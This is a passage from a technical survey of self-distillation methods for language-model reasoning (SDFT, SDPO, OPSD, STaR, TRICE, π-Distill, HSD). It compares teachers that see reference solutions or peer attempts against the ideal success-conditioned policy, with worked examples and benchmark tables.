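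The teacher alone does not account for these gains. On tool use, training the student offline on the same teacher's responses worked less well than SDFT. Updating the teacher also helped, because a frozen one fell behind the improving student. Using the current student as the teacher made training unstable, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a slowly moving average of the student's parameters. SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and four times as long.

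The student's score depended heavily on what the teacher's prompt contained. On the disaster questions, the student scored 89% when the teacher had both the article and the answer, 75% when it had only the article, and lower still when it had only the answer. π+ doesn't vary in this way, because it conditions on the event of success, which is the same however one describes it.

Whether self-distillation appears to reduce forgetting depends on the method it is compared with. Wang and colleagues studied SDPO, a related method whose teacher sees feedback or a successful attempt, and compared it with GRPO instead of fine-tuning. They trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a frozen teacher, SDPO scored 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage but only 34.4% after the last. Its final tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the original model.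 GRPO finished above the original model in every category. Self-distillation may therefore cause less forgetting than imitation of demonstrations but more than reinforcement learning, though the two papers used different models and tasks.

### Where the substitute departs from π+

None of these experiments compared the teacher with π+ directly. The two differ in four respects, any of which can affect a token score.

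A reference solution shows only one of the correct continuations that π+ averages over at each prefix, in proportion to how often the model would write them. In *One Teacher, Many Views*, Saadi and Wang (2026) tested how much the choice of solution matters by giving a Qwen3 teacher two valid solutions to the same problem, one at a time, and comparing its predictions on the same student prefixes. In one example, the two sets of five most probable tokens shared only one token. To reduce this dependence, they hide random parts of the solution in several copies of the prompt and average the resulting predictions. With four copies, the predictions depended less on the choice of solution for 80.4% of 500 problems, and the trained 8-billion-parameter model averaged 66.1% on three competitions, up from 64.8%. Because the copies all come from one solution, the average still leaves out approaches that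 this solution does not use.

A solution in the prompt also influences the style and format of the response. Students trained with SDFT sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues suppressed this habit by ignoring the first few tokens in training, which they call a heuristic fix. The effect is harder to spot later in a response. In a coding example from Shen, Huang and colleagues, stock phrases and the word "import" scored as highly as the choice of algorithm. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a solution in the prompt raised the probability of words like "Given" and lowered that of "Wait" and "Maybe", which models use when reconsidering their approach. Under π+, such words lose probability only if they make success less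 likely.

The solution in the prompt may be one the model would never write. π+ consists of the model's own correct responses, whereas a textbook solution may use a theorem or notation that the model does not. The student then learns to begin an argument that it may be unable to finish. In a small comparison on two kinds of number puzzle, *H²SD* (2026) replaced the external hint in the teacher's context with the student's own verified response for successful attempts. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 61.5% on one kind and from 41.3% to 43.2% on the other, differences small enough to be noise.

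Finally, the model may copy the answer instead of solving the problem. Prompt writers try to prevent this. For example, a teacher prompt in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes the instruction "do not copy or paraphrase it" and a request for independent reasoning. But the answer is still in the prompt. In the derivative example, π+ hardly penalizes the 8 that the student writes after "f′(2) = 6 + 2 =", as long as the student sometimes notices its mistake later. A teacher inclined to copy the correct answer, 14, might give the 8 a probability of only 0.5, for a score of about −0.7, even though the 8 is correct arithmetic.

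### A good teacher that gives the wrong advice

Results on a test like the one on ToolAlpaca can be excellent despite these departures. In the earlier example, a solution can open with step A, B or C, and the model's overall success rate is 0.36. Suppose the reference solution happens to open with B, and a teacher with this solution in its prompt gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03 (these numbers are invented for illustration).

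| First step | π | Success value after the step | π+ | Teacher | Ideal score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.07 | −0.59 | −2.15 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.90 | +0.33 | +1.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.03 | +0.92 | −1.20 |

If the model drew only its first step from this teacher and then continued as usual, it would succeed with probability 0.07 × 0.2 + 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.49. The ideal teacher achieves 0.50, so the two are practically equal by average reward. But this teacher gives C, the best step, a score of −1.20, while the ideal teacher gives it +0.92. Training on this score would make C rarer, even though nine in ten rollouts that open with it succeed.

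The error doesn't show in the average because the teacher moves most of A's probability to B, which makes up for the loss on C. The harm appears later. Suppose the success values after each step stay fixed, and the student repeatedly learns to match π+, which is recomputed for the new student each time. C's probability rises to 0.25, 0.45 and then 0.63, and the success rate approaches 0.9. A student that always follows the reference to B never gets a success rate above 0.5.

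A check for minimal deviation would be more likely to expose this teacher if it used π+ as the standard. On the first step, the teacher is 0.80 nats from the model, while π+ is only 0.17 nats away. The teacher also triples the probability of B, which is more than π+ could do under any success values consistent with the overall success rate of 0.36, since it can multiply a probability by at most 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

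Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, give the general condition for such a reversal. They write the teacher's score as the ideal score plus an error, so the sign flips exactly when the error has the opposite sign to the ideal score and is larger in magnitude. For C, the ideal score is +0.92 and the error is −2.12. They split the error into a judgment error, which remains after averaging over equivalent wordings of the privileged text, and a preference error, which comes from the particular wording.

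The paper's own example shows that wording alone can change the sign of a step's score. A model chooses between two steps with equal probability. The better step leads to success 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, so π+ gives the better step a probability of 0.8 and a score of +0.47. Suppose the teacher gives this step a probability of 0.9 under one wording of the privileged text and 0.3 under another. The teacher's average is 0.6, which favours the better step, though less strongly than π+ does. With the second wording, however, the step's score is −0.51.

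A small error can reverse the sign of a token's score. At most tokens of a long response, π+ nearly matches the model, so the ideal score is close to zero and a slight bias toward the reference's phrasing is enough to outweigh it. How often real teachers make such errors has to be measured. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), for one, found that a rollout's average score separated correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem no better than chance.

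### What the substitute offers in return

Putting a known solution in the prompt takes far less compute than conditioning on success. One forward pass of the teacher gives a score for every possible next token at every position in a rollout, and repeating the pass with an updated teacher takes no more compute than the first.

The substitute is also not bound by the limit on how far π+ can raise a probability. If the reference solution in the example had opened with C, a teacher that gave C a probability of 0.90 and the other two steps 0.05 each would have reached a one-step success rate of 0.845, compared with the ideal teacher's 0.50. The substitute can therefore do better or worse than π+, depending on which correct solution the dataset contains.

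Most importantly, unlike π+, the substitute is defined where the model never succeeds. A teacher with a solution in its prompt still makes predictions there, and those predictions can contain information the model lacked. The clearest example is the disaster questions, where the model went from 0% to 89% on facts it had no way of knowing. In such cases the teacher cannot approximate π+. Zhao and colleagues instead justify their version by analogy with a student who fails at a problem, then reads a solution and works out why each step holds.

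That justification requires a model that can use what it reads. Shenfeld and colleagues found that on the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, about four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. They also had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning.

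## Training methods that show the teacher a solution

A model with a solution in its prompt can write a new solution or assign probabilities to text that the student wrote. The older methods train the student to imitate the new solution, and some also correct for the model having seen the answer. On-policy self-distillation uses only the probabilities.

### Imitating what the informed model writes

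*STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced an early version. It needs problems with known answers, but not worked solutions. The model first attempts each problem unaided, and the training program keeps any reasoning that reaches the correct answer. When the model fails, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it, a step called rationalization. The program also keeps this reasoning if it ends in the correct answer. It then deletes the hints and fine-tunes the model on all the reasoning it kept, as though the model had found it unaided. The cycle repeats with the improved model.

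Fine-tuning on the unaided successes alone would train the model toward π+. Rationalization adds problems that the model cannot yet solve, but the added reasoning comes from a different distribution. In the earlier example, a model that had read a solution chose A, B or C as its first step with probabilities 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03. If it then continues as usual, 92% of its correct responses open with B, compared with 42% under π+. A student that imitates these responses will almost always open with B, although C leads to success far more often than B does.

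Checking the final answer does not prevent this. Zelikman and colleagues also note that on yes-or-no questions, a lot of bad reasoning passes the check by reaching the right answer by chance. The starting model must also do better than chance for the cycle to start, and GPT-2 could not manage this even in arithmetic. STaR is now mainly of historical interest, partly because it discards failed attempts without learning from them.

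### Correcting for the hint

Importance sampling is the standard correction for samples that come from the wrong distribution. It weights each sample by its probability under the right distribution divided by its probability under the one that produced it. If the informed model answers problem q with response o while the text c is in its prompt, the weight is

w(o) = π(o|q) · R(o) / π(o|q, c).

This leaves out the factor 1/Z, which is the same for every response and cancels when we rescale the weights to add up to one. Incorrect responses get a weight of zero. Correct responses get a large weight if the model would readily have written them without the hint, and a small one if they depended on it. In the example, the weights recover π+ exactly:

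| First step | Informed model opens with it and succeeds | Weight | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.014 | 0.6/0.07 = 8.57 | 0.12 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.450 | 0.3/0.90 = 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.417 |
| C | 0.027 | 0.1/0.03 = 3.33 | 0.09 | 0.250 |

The weights become a problem for longer responses. The log of a correct response's weight is minus the sum of its token scores, and over thousands of tokens this sum can vary so much between responses that a few of them carry nearly all the weight. If the log weights are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then n weighted responses are equivalent to about n · exp(−σ²) draws from π+. A thousand responses are equivalent to about 368 draws when σ is 1, but when σ is 3, it takes about 8,000 responses to match a single draw. A model that solves the problem once in a thousand attempts could produce that draw with fewer responses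 by sampling without a hint.

*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan et al., 2023) avoids the weights. Its algorithm, TRICE, stores one piece of reasoning for each problem, which the model initially writes with the answer as a hint. Whenever training returns to the problem, the model makes one new attempt without the hint. If the attempt is correct, it replaces the stored reasoning, so every replacement is a sample from π+. The model then trains on the stored reasoning, whether or not it was just replaced. Stored samples become outdated as training changes the model, so the method relies on replacing them quickly relative to those changes.

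In TRICE, the hinted reasoning for a problem with success rate Z is still in place after n visits with probability (1 − Z)ⁿ. This probability is about 1% after ten visits if Z is 0.36, but still 37% after a thousand visits if Z is 0.001. So TRICE mostly trains on hinted reasoning for the hardest problems, much as STaR does.

Variational methods instead train the informed writer so that its samples need less correction. For any writer T that produces only correct responses, the earlier identity for KL divergence can be rearranged as

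log Z = KL(T ‖ π+) − KL(T ‖ π).

The first term on the right is never negative, so −KL(T ‖ π) is a lower bound on the log of the model's success rate. Training T to stay close to the model while still answering correctly brings T closer to π+. Training the model toward T then raises the bound.

*RAVR* (2025), short for reference-answer-guided variational reasoning, applies this approach to current reasoning models. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RAVR on general questions averaged 44.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.5% for GRPO and 37.2% for the untrained model. About three quarters of the lead over GRPO comes from one set of graduate-level science questions, on which RAVR scored 40.9% and GRPO scored 35.0%. On four mathematics benchmarks, the two methods differed by 0.3 points.

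### Scoring the student's own attempt

If the informed model writes nothing, there are no samples to correct. The on-policy self-distillation of Zhao and colleagues, known as OPSD, works this way, as in the derivative example. The teacher's prompt differs from the student's only by the reference solution and a request to "try to solve this problem using your own approach". Each training step has four parts:

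1. The program draws 32 problems with their reference solutions.
2. The student writes one response to each problem, stopping after 1,024 tokens at the latest.
3. The program runs the student and the teacher over each response and records both next-token distributions at every position.
4. It averages the divergence between the two distributions over all positions and updates the student to reduce it. The teacher stays fixed.

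For a response of N tokens, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σₙ KL(Tₙ ‖ Sₙ),

where Tₙ and Sₙ are the teacher's and student's distributions for token n, both given the student's own text up to that point. Zhao and colleagues tried several divergences on the smallest Qwen3 model, which started at 36.7% on the 2025 AIME. After 50 steps, forward KL had raised this to 43.9% and reverse KL to only 37.5%. After 100 steps, the scores were 41.1% and 35.0%.

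The loss needs another component because words that reflect a style of writing can outweigh mathematical ones. Zhao and colleagues sorted tokens into style words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "therefore", and mathematical words, such as "factor" and "equation". In the configuration they used for training, the 8-billion-parameter model's average divergence was 0.79 nats at style words and 0.06 at mathematical words. These averages come from only ten problems, but the difference is large. The configuration probably contributes to the difference, since the student writes with thinking mode off while the teacher has it on. Zhao and colleagues chose this combination because it gave the strongest signal on mathematical tokens, and it also produced the best trained models.

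Their remedy is to cap how much each vocabulary entry can contribute to the divergence. Suppose the teacher gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 at some position and the student gives it 0.01. The entry then contributes 0.6 · log(0.6/0.01), or 2.46. In the derivative example, the opening bracket contributes 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5), or 0.53. A cap of 1 would leave the bracket's contribution unchanged and reduce that of "Wait" to 1. Once an entry exceeds the cap, small changes in the student's probability no longer affect its contribution, so the loss stops pushing the student toward that token. The cap applies to style and substance alike, so it would also remove the push toward a mathematical step to which the teacher gave a high probability and the student a very low one. In a test on the smallest model, the cap kept performance from deteriorating during training.

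Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO on three mathematics competitions, in thinking mode. The scores are averages over the three, in percent:

| Qwen3 model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | GRPO, peak | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

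The peak columns overstate both methods' performance, because the best results were chosen using the test questions. For OPSD, the peak also combines different checkpoints for different competitions, so no single 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.8. The best one averaged 64.3, and the best 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.8. These scores are effectively tied with GRPO's peaks, at 0.3 and 0.1 points higher. OPSD has a clear advantage only with the smallest model, and in that run GRPO soon lost much of its training signal.

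OPSD reached these scores by sampling at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens each, a limit 125 times as high. OPSD also trained for only 100 steps, compared with 500 for GRPO, though training it longer could make its performance collapse. Letting the student write 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024 brought no consistent gain, perhaps because a long prefix already determines much of what comes next and leaves the teacher less to correct. These token counts exclude the reference solutions that OPSD requires, which a stronger model had written beforehand, whereas GRPO needs only the final answers.

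### Matching the teacher as reinforcement learning

As the argument for SDFT noted, matching the teacher under reverse KL is a form of reinforcement learning. The derivation for a single token is short. Fix a prefix, and let p(v) and q(v) be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v. The reverse KL is

D = Σ p(v) · [log p(v) − log q(v)].

Now take the gradient with respect to the student's parameters, treating the teacher as a constant. By the product rule, there are two terms:

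∇D = Σ ∇p(v) · [log p(v) − log q(v)] + Σ p(v) · ∇log p(v).

In the second sum, p(v) · ∇log p(v) is just ∇p(v). The probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and this sum vanishes. Rewriting ∇p(v) in the same way in the first sum, and flipping the sign because training moves downhill, leaves

−∇D = Σ p(v) · s(v) · ∇log p(v), where s(v) = log q(v) − log p(v).

This is the basic policy gradient for a single choice of token, with the token score s(v) as the reward. Hübotter and colleagues derive it for their method. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that subtracts the average score, which is −D, so a token's advantage becomes s(v) + D. In the derivative example, the advantage is +1.10 for the bracket and −1.10 for the plus sign.

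A training program can use this result by scoring only the token the student wrote, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, or by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary. Scoring only the sampled token takes less memory but is noisier. Zhao and colleagues compared this sampled version with their full-vocabulary loss on the 4-billion-parameter model, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight responses was correct. The model trained with the full-vocabulary loss solved 84.1% of the problems on the 2025 AIME and 60.0% on another competition, compared with 82.1% and 57.3% for the sampled version.

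Reverse KL is slow to teach the student steps it would rarely try, because the update weights each score by the student's own probability. Suppose the student gives a useful step probability p = 0.001, the teacher gives it q = 0.3, and a single alternative takes the rest. Forward KL pushes up the step's logit, the raw output that the network converts into a probability, in proportion to q − p, which is 0.299. Reverse KL pushes it up in proportion to p · (s + D), where s = log(q/p) is the step's score and D is the reverse KL. This is 0.006, or about fifty times less. This difference may partly explain why forward KL worked better for Zhao and colleagues, whose reference solutions contain steps the student would seldom write.

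The equivalence with reinforcement learning holds only for one token after a fixed prefix. The formula ignores the fact that changing the student also changes which prefixes it will reach later. An exact gradient for the whole response would add a term for each token's effect on later divergences. Hübotter and colleagues tried this and found no gain that justified the extra complexity. Leaving the term out would do no harm if the teacher were π+, since the ideal score of a token already accounts for everything that can follow it. A teacher that has only read a solution may give scores that don't fully account for what follows.

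Like the argument for SDFT, the derivation holds whether or not the teacher's guidance is good. Liu and colleagues warn that the teacher may reinforce plausible tokens in a rollout already heading for a wrong answer, so they add the matching loss to a GRPO-style reward and apply it only to rollouts that beat their group's average. The loss's weight rises over the first 50 steps and then declines to zero by the end of training. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model finished at 38.0% on AIME 2024 and 32.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.0% and 24.2% for GRPO. But when the student never solves a problem, every rollout has the same reward, so the matching loss is never applied. The method therefore gives up the substitute's main advantage over π+ in exchange for protection against bad guidance.

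### Learning from successful attempts and error messages

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, does not need a dataset of solutions. It samples a group of rollouts for each problem, as GRPO does. To score a failed rollout, it puts a successful one from the same group in the teacher's prompt, along with any output from the environment, such as an error message. The prompt ends with an instruction to solve the original question correctly. It leaves out the failed attempt, because including it made the teacher too likely to repeat it. A successful rollout serves as its own reference, so the teacher scores a text that is already in its prompt and will probably assign high probability to most of it.

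Robert and Qader place SDPO and OPSD in the same family and note that SDPO suits tasks such as coding, where an environment can respond to an attempt. SDPO's clearest success came on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generations. The error messages explain part of this advantage, since SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged the teacher's scores over each rollout so that every token got the same credit. Separate credit for each token improved the result further.

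On science questions and tool use, SDPO could use only successful attempts. It averaged 70.2% across two models and five subjects, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. After five hours of training, it scored higher than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons, but chemistry accounts for about nine tenths of the total difference. In chemistry, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, GRPO was about three points better with both models.

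Hübotter and colleagues also tested directly whether the teacher should write solutions or score the student's. As a baseline, they had the teacher write its own solutions to the programming problems and fine-tuned the student on the successful ones, much as in STaR. This took twice as many generations per step and reached 42.7%, six points below SDPO. The teacher had the same kind of information in both cases, so SDPO's advantage seems to come from training on the student's own text and from having a score for every token.

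Even a teacher that cannot solve a problem may give useful scores. One experiment used nine programming problems on which the untrained model had less than a 3% chance of producing at least one success in 64 attempts. SDPO was applied to one problem at a time, updating the model after each batch of 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53% of runs, compared with 42% for repeated sampling without training and 36% for a conversation in which the model kept seeing its past feedback. The initial teacher's accuracy was below 1% on almost all of these problems and ten somewhat easier ones, and exactly zero on 78% of the combined set. Nine problems is a small sample, but the result complements the earlier example of a teacher that solved problems well and still scored the best step badly.

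The model has to be able to interpret the feedback. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. For the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a mixture that gave GRPO's credit 90% of the weight worked better than SDPO alone, but for the 8-billion-parameter model the same mixture worked slightly worse.

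### Training the teacher as well

A model can be trained to use privileged context well. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for small models to learn from records of a much larger one, DeepSeek-V3.1, carrying out tasks with tools. Many developers hide their models' reasoning, so the teacher saw only the larger model's actions, given as full tool calls, tool names, or a hint that the small model had written from the record. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans trips under constraints, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially scored lower on training tasks with some kinds of context than with none.

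Their method, π-Distill, uses one set of parameters for both roles and has the teacher write the rollouts. It maximizes a weighted sum of two objectives,

α · J(teacher) + (1 − α) · J(student).

The teacher's objective is its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the student. On its own, this objective is maximized by the optimal policy that Shenfeld and colleagues assumed a demonstration in the prompt would produce, which approaches π+ as β shrinks. π-Distill therefore trains the prompted model toward the success-conditioned policy instead of assuming that the two are already similar, although the model may not reach it because of shared parameters and limited training.

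The student's objective multiplies the reward of each teacher rollout by the importance weight, which is the student's probability of that rollout divided by the teacher's. The weighted rewards estimate the reward the student would get on its own rollouts. A penalty on the KL divergence from teacher to student also pulls the student toward the teacher's predictions.

Penaloza and colleagues also tested an on-policy alternative in which the student writes the rollouts and receives the task reward minus a reverse-KL penalty. They call it on-policy self-distillation, but unlike Zhao and colleagues' method, it includes a verifier's reward. The table shows percentage success rates on TravelPlanner and on the retail tasks of τ-Bench, a customer service simulation. The conventional pipeline fine-tunes on DeepSeek's full reasoning, which the other methods don't use, and then applies reinforcement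 learning.

| Training method | TravelPlanner, 4B | TravelPlanner, 8B | τ-Bench retail, 4B | τ-Bench retail, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 23.6 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.1 | 27.5 | 15.2 | 23.9 |
| Conventional pipeline | 26.4 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Reward with reverse-KL penalty | 29.8 | 37.5 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill, student objective only (α = 0) | 28.5 | 40.7 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
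| π-Distill, both (α = 0.5) | 33.8 | 41.1 | 22.6 | 30.6 |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only (α = 1) | 28.2 | 44.1 | 22.5 | 29.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model gained more from DeepSeek's actions than from its full reasoning, and on TravelPlanner it came within a point of DeepSeek's 45.0%. These are means over three runs, which sometimes differed by several points on TravelPlanner, so the ranking of the three π-Distill variants is uncertain. In the last row, the student improved by more than 20 points even though it had no objective of its own, because training the teacher changed the parameters they share.

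Sharing parameters between teacher and student can also hurt performance. When the context barely changed the teacher's behaviour to begin with, training only the teacher sometimes taught it to ignore the context. Teacher and student then became nearly identical, and performance fell below that of plain reinforcement learning. Training both roles at once worked most reliably across models and kinds of context. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed every task even with the context in its prompt, so Penaloza and colleagues had to fine-tune it on DeepSeek's reasoning before applying any of these methods.

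### Frozen, averaged and live teachers

A self-teacher can keep the parameters the model had before training, use those of the current student, or follow the student slowly. Zhao and colleagues freeze the teacher, which they found made training more stable and kept the student from drifting too far from the original model. Hübotter and colleagues compared four choices on the programming problems, measuring accuracy in percent over the first 90 steps:

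| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Live: the current student's parameters | 36.1 | 29.8 |
| Frozen: the initial parameters | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| Moving average of the student's parameters | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| Blend of initial and current predictions | 50.6 | 45.6 |

Training with the live teacher eventually diverged. A plausible reason is that nothing keeps the teacher close to the original model. If the solution in the prompt makes the teacher a little terser, the student learns to be terser, and the next teacher starts from that student, so the same change can repeat at every step.

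The moving average shifts each of the teacher's parameters 1% of the way toward the student's at every step, so a change in the student takes about 69 steps to pass halfway into the teacher. This smooths out brief swings in the student, but the teacher still follows steady drift. The blend raises the initial teacher's probability for each token to the power 0.99, multiplies it by the current teacher's probability raised to the power 0.01, and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the initial teacher dominates however long training lasts.

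Hübotter and colleagues attribute the small advantage of these two teachers over the frozen one to the teacher's improvement during training. This explanation is doubtful because the blend scored highest while staying almost frozen. With three runs per teacher, the differences in best accuracy could also be due to chance, although the differences in average accuracy are larger than the reported errors. The evidence against an unregularized live teacher is much stronger, and Shenfeld and colleagues found the same instability with SDFT. In their experiments, the frozen teacher fell behind the student, so freezing is probably a greater disadvantage in longer training than in the hundred steps that Zhao and colleagues used.

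A live teacher, whose predictions are computed with the current parameters, can work when something else keeps the student stable. Liu and colleagues use a live teacher, but most of the learning comes from the verifier's reward. The matching loss has a weight of at most 0.001, and a separate penalty keeps the student near the original model. Penaloza and colleagues also combine a live teacher with a reward.

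### Use in a released model

At least one company, the code editor maker Cursor, has used a related method in a commercial product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the method and announces the product, a coding model built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. TechTalks covered the release in May 2026 in *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs*. The model's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single bad step has little effect on the final reward. For example, if the model calls a tool that does not exist, it gets an error message and continues, perhaps with hundreds of valid calls.

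Cursor inserts a short hint just before a faulty turn, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. The model with the hint is the teacher, and a KL loss moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's for that turn only. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole rollout. Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but its announcement doesn't compare results with and without the method. Unlike a reference solution, a list of available tools identifies the error in one step without giving the teacher a finished answer to copy.

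## Final answer, worked solution or the model's own successful attempt

For a mathematics problem, the teacher's prompt can contain the final answer alone, a worked solution from the dataset, or a correct attempt that the student has just made. A worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, whereas Cursor's hints are short. π+ is the same whichever text is used, but the teacher's predictions depend on the text, so the choice affects how well the teacher can stand in for π+.

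### The information in a bare answer

A final answer is the cheapest reference to obtain, but it contains little information. Li, Hong and Lan make this precise with mutual information, which measures in nats how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let a be the answer to problem q, and let o be a rollout with tokens o₁ to o_N. Then

Σₙ I(oₙ; a | q, o₁ … oₙ₋₁) = I(o; a | q) ≤ H(a | q) ≤ log K,

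where K is the number of possible answers. The equality splits the information about the whole rollout into a contribution from each token. The first inequality holds because an answer cannot provide more information than it contains, which is its entropy H. The second holds because entropy is greatest when all K answers are equally likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the limit is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats for the entire rollout. Over 500 tokens, that averages 0.014 nats per token.

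Li and colleagues also measured the average size of the token score, ignoring its sign, on rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With worked solutions in the teacher's prompt, it was 0.90 nats on one benchmark and 0.53 on another. With bare answers, it was 0.089 on MATH problems with numerical answers and 0.039 on AIME, and it rose mainly near the end, where the rollout states its answer. (A score of 0.039 does not break the limit of 0.014. For small scores, the information is roughly half the square of the score, which here is less than 0.001.)

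They conclude that the weakness lies in the answer itself, whatever the model's ability. The limit does not support this, because π+ fits within it. The KL divergence from π+ to the model is −log Z for a whole response. At a success rate of 22%, roughly what this model achieved on AIME, that is 1.5 nats, and it exceeds 6.9 nats only if the model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. When the verifier only compares final answers, a response passes exactly when it ends in the correct answer, so a perfect Bayesian reader could compute π+ from the answer alone. That requires working out how likely the model is to reach the answer after each possible next token. A network that cannot solve the problem probably cannot do this either in its single pass over the rollout, so it lacks computation more than information.

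The ideal teacher also nearly matches the student at most tokens, so small scores are not a problem in themselves. But the few large scores need to fall on the tokens that decide the outcome.

### A correct attempt from the same batch

Li and colleagues' remedy, Hindsight Self-Distillation (HSD), uses the group of rollouts that GRPO already samples. For each rollout, HSD randomly picks a peer, meaning another rollout in the group that passed the verifier, and puts it in the teacher's prompt with the final answer. If no other rollout passed, the teacher gets only the answer. The student then learns to match the teacher under forward KL (which Li and colleagues call reverse KL). SDPO also shows the teacher successful attempts, but Li and colleagues describe it as using environment feedback such as error messages, so their comparison may not cover SDPO with successful attempts.

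Each peer is an exact sample from π+, but showing one to the teacher does not make the teacher's distribution equal to π+. In the earlier example, successful attempts open with step A, B or C in the proportions 0.333, 0.417 and 0.250, whereas a teacher that copied its peer would put nearly all its probability on a single step. Averaged over many peers, such teachers would give exactly those proportions, and forward KL moves the student toward the average. In HSD, the teacher should therefore ideally copy its peer at the start of a response. The same holds at later prefixes as long as the student's text is identical to the peer's. Once they differ, there is no next token to copy, and the argument no longer applies.

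HSD's main effect should therefore appear at the first token where a failed rollout differs from its peer. Before that token, the two texts match. At that token, the teacher gives the peer's choice a high probability and the student's a low score. Afterward, the texts differ more and more, and the peer has less influence. Li and colleagues aligned 512 failed rollouts at this point and found the expected pattern. The average score was close to zero beforehand, peaked at about 0.8 to 1.05 nats depending on the problem's difficulty, and returned to its earlier level within about 20 tokens. There was no peak when the prompt contained only the answer.

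They also report that 55% of HSD's total score, summed as absolute values, fell within eight tokens of the divergence point, compared with 19% for the answer-only teacher. These are probably shares of the total within a window of about 100 tokens around that point, because the answer-only figures at every distance are close to those of an even spread over such a window.

The first difference between a failed attempt and its peer need not be the mistake. Two attempts sampled independently will often differ in wording long before either goes wrong, and the median failed attempt on the 2025 AIME shared only its first 58 tokens with its peer. A teacher that copies will penalize the student's word at that point even if it means the same as the peer's, whereas π+ would give it a score near zero. In one of the paper's examples, the two texts agree for 311 tokens until the student makes an arithmetic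 slip, where the teacher gives the correct number a probability of 0.83, compared with the student's 0.04. Such cases are probably uncommon, given how early attempts usually diverge. The formal guarantee is also weak, because it establishes only that the peer's token has a nonzero probability under π+, which is true of any token from which the model could still succeed.

HSD can correct a failed rollout this way only if another rollout in the group succeeded. For a success rate p and group size G, the share of rollouts that fail and have a successful peer is

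(1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹).

With eight rollouts and a success rate of 25%, the chance that a given rollout fails and at least one of the other seven succeeds is 0.75 × (1 − 0.75⁷), or 65%, which is close to the maximum. It falls to 29% at a success rate of 5%, and to 7% at 1%. Measured coverage averaged 30% over the training of the 8-billion-parameter model, with eight rollouts per problem. Increasing the group size from 4 to 16 raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 25.4% to 30.8%.

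The table shows the percentage of correct responses for base models of two sizes, averaged over 16 samples per problem. The OPSD baseline here gives its teacher only the final answer, while the original OPSD used worked solutions.

| Method | Text in the teacher's prompt | 8B: MATH-500 | 8B: AIME 2024 | 8B: AIME 2025 | 32B: MATH-500 | 32B: AIME 2024 | 32B: AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
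| GRPO | No teacher | 78.4 | 24.5 | 21.6 | 85.2 | 38.7 | 34.5 |
| SDFT | Worked solution | 80.6 | 26.4 | 23.5 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| OPSD | Final answer | 80.9 | 27.3 | 24.4 | 87.0 | 41.5 | 37.1 |
| GRPO with OPSD | Final answer | 81.9 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| HSD | Peer and final answer | 83.6 | 31.4 | 28.1 | 89.4 | 46.0 | 41.7 |

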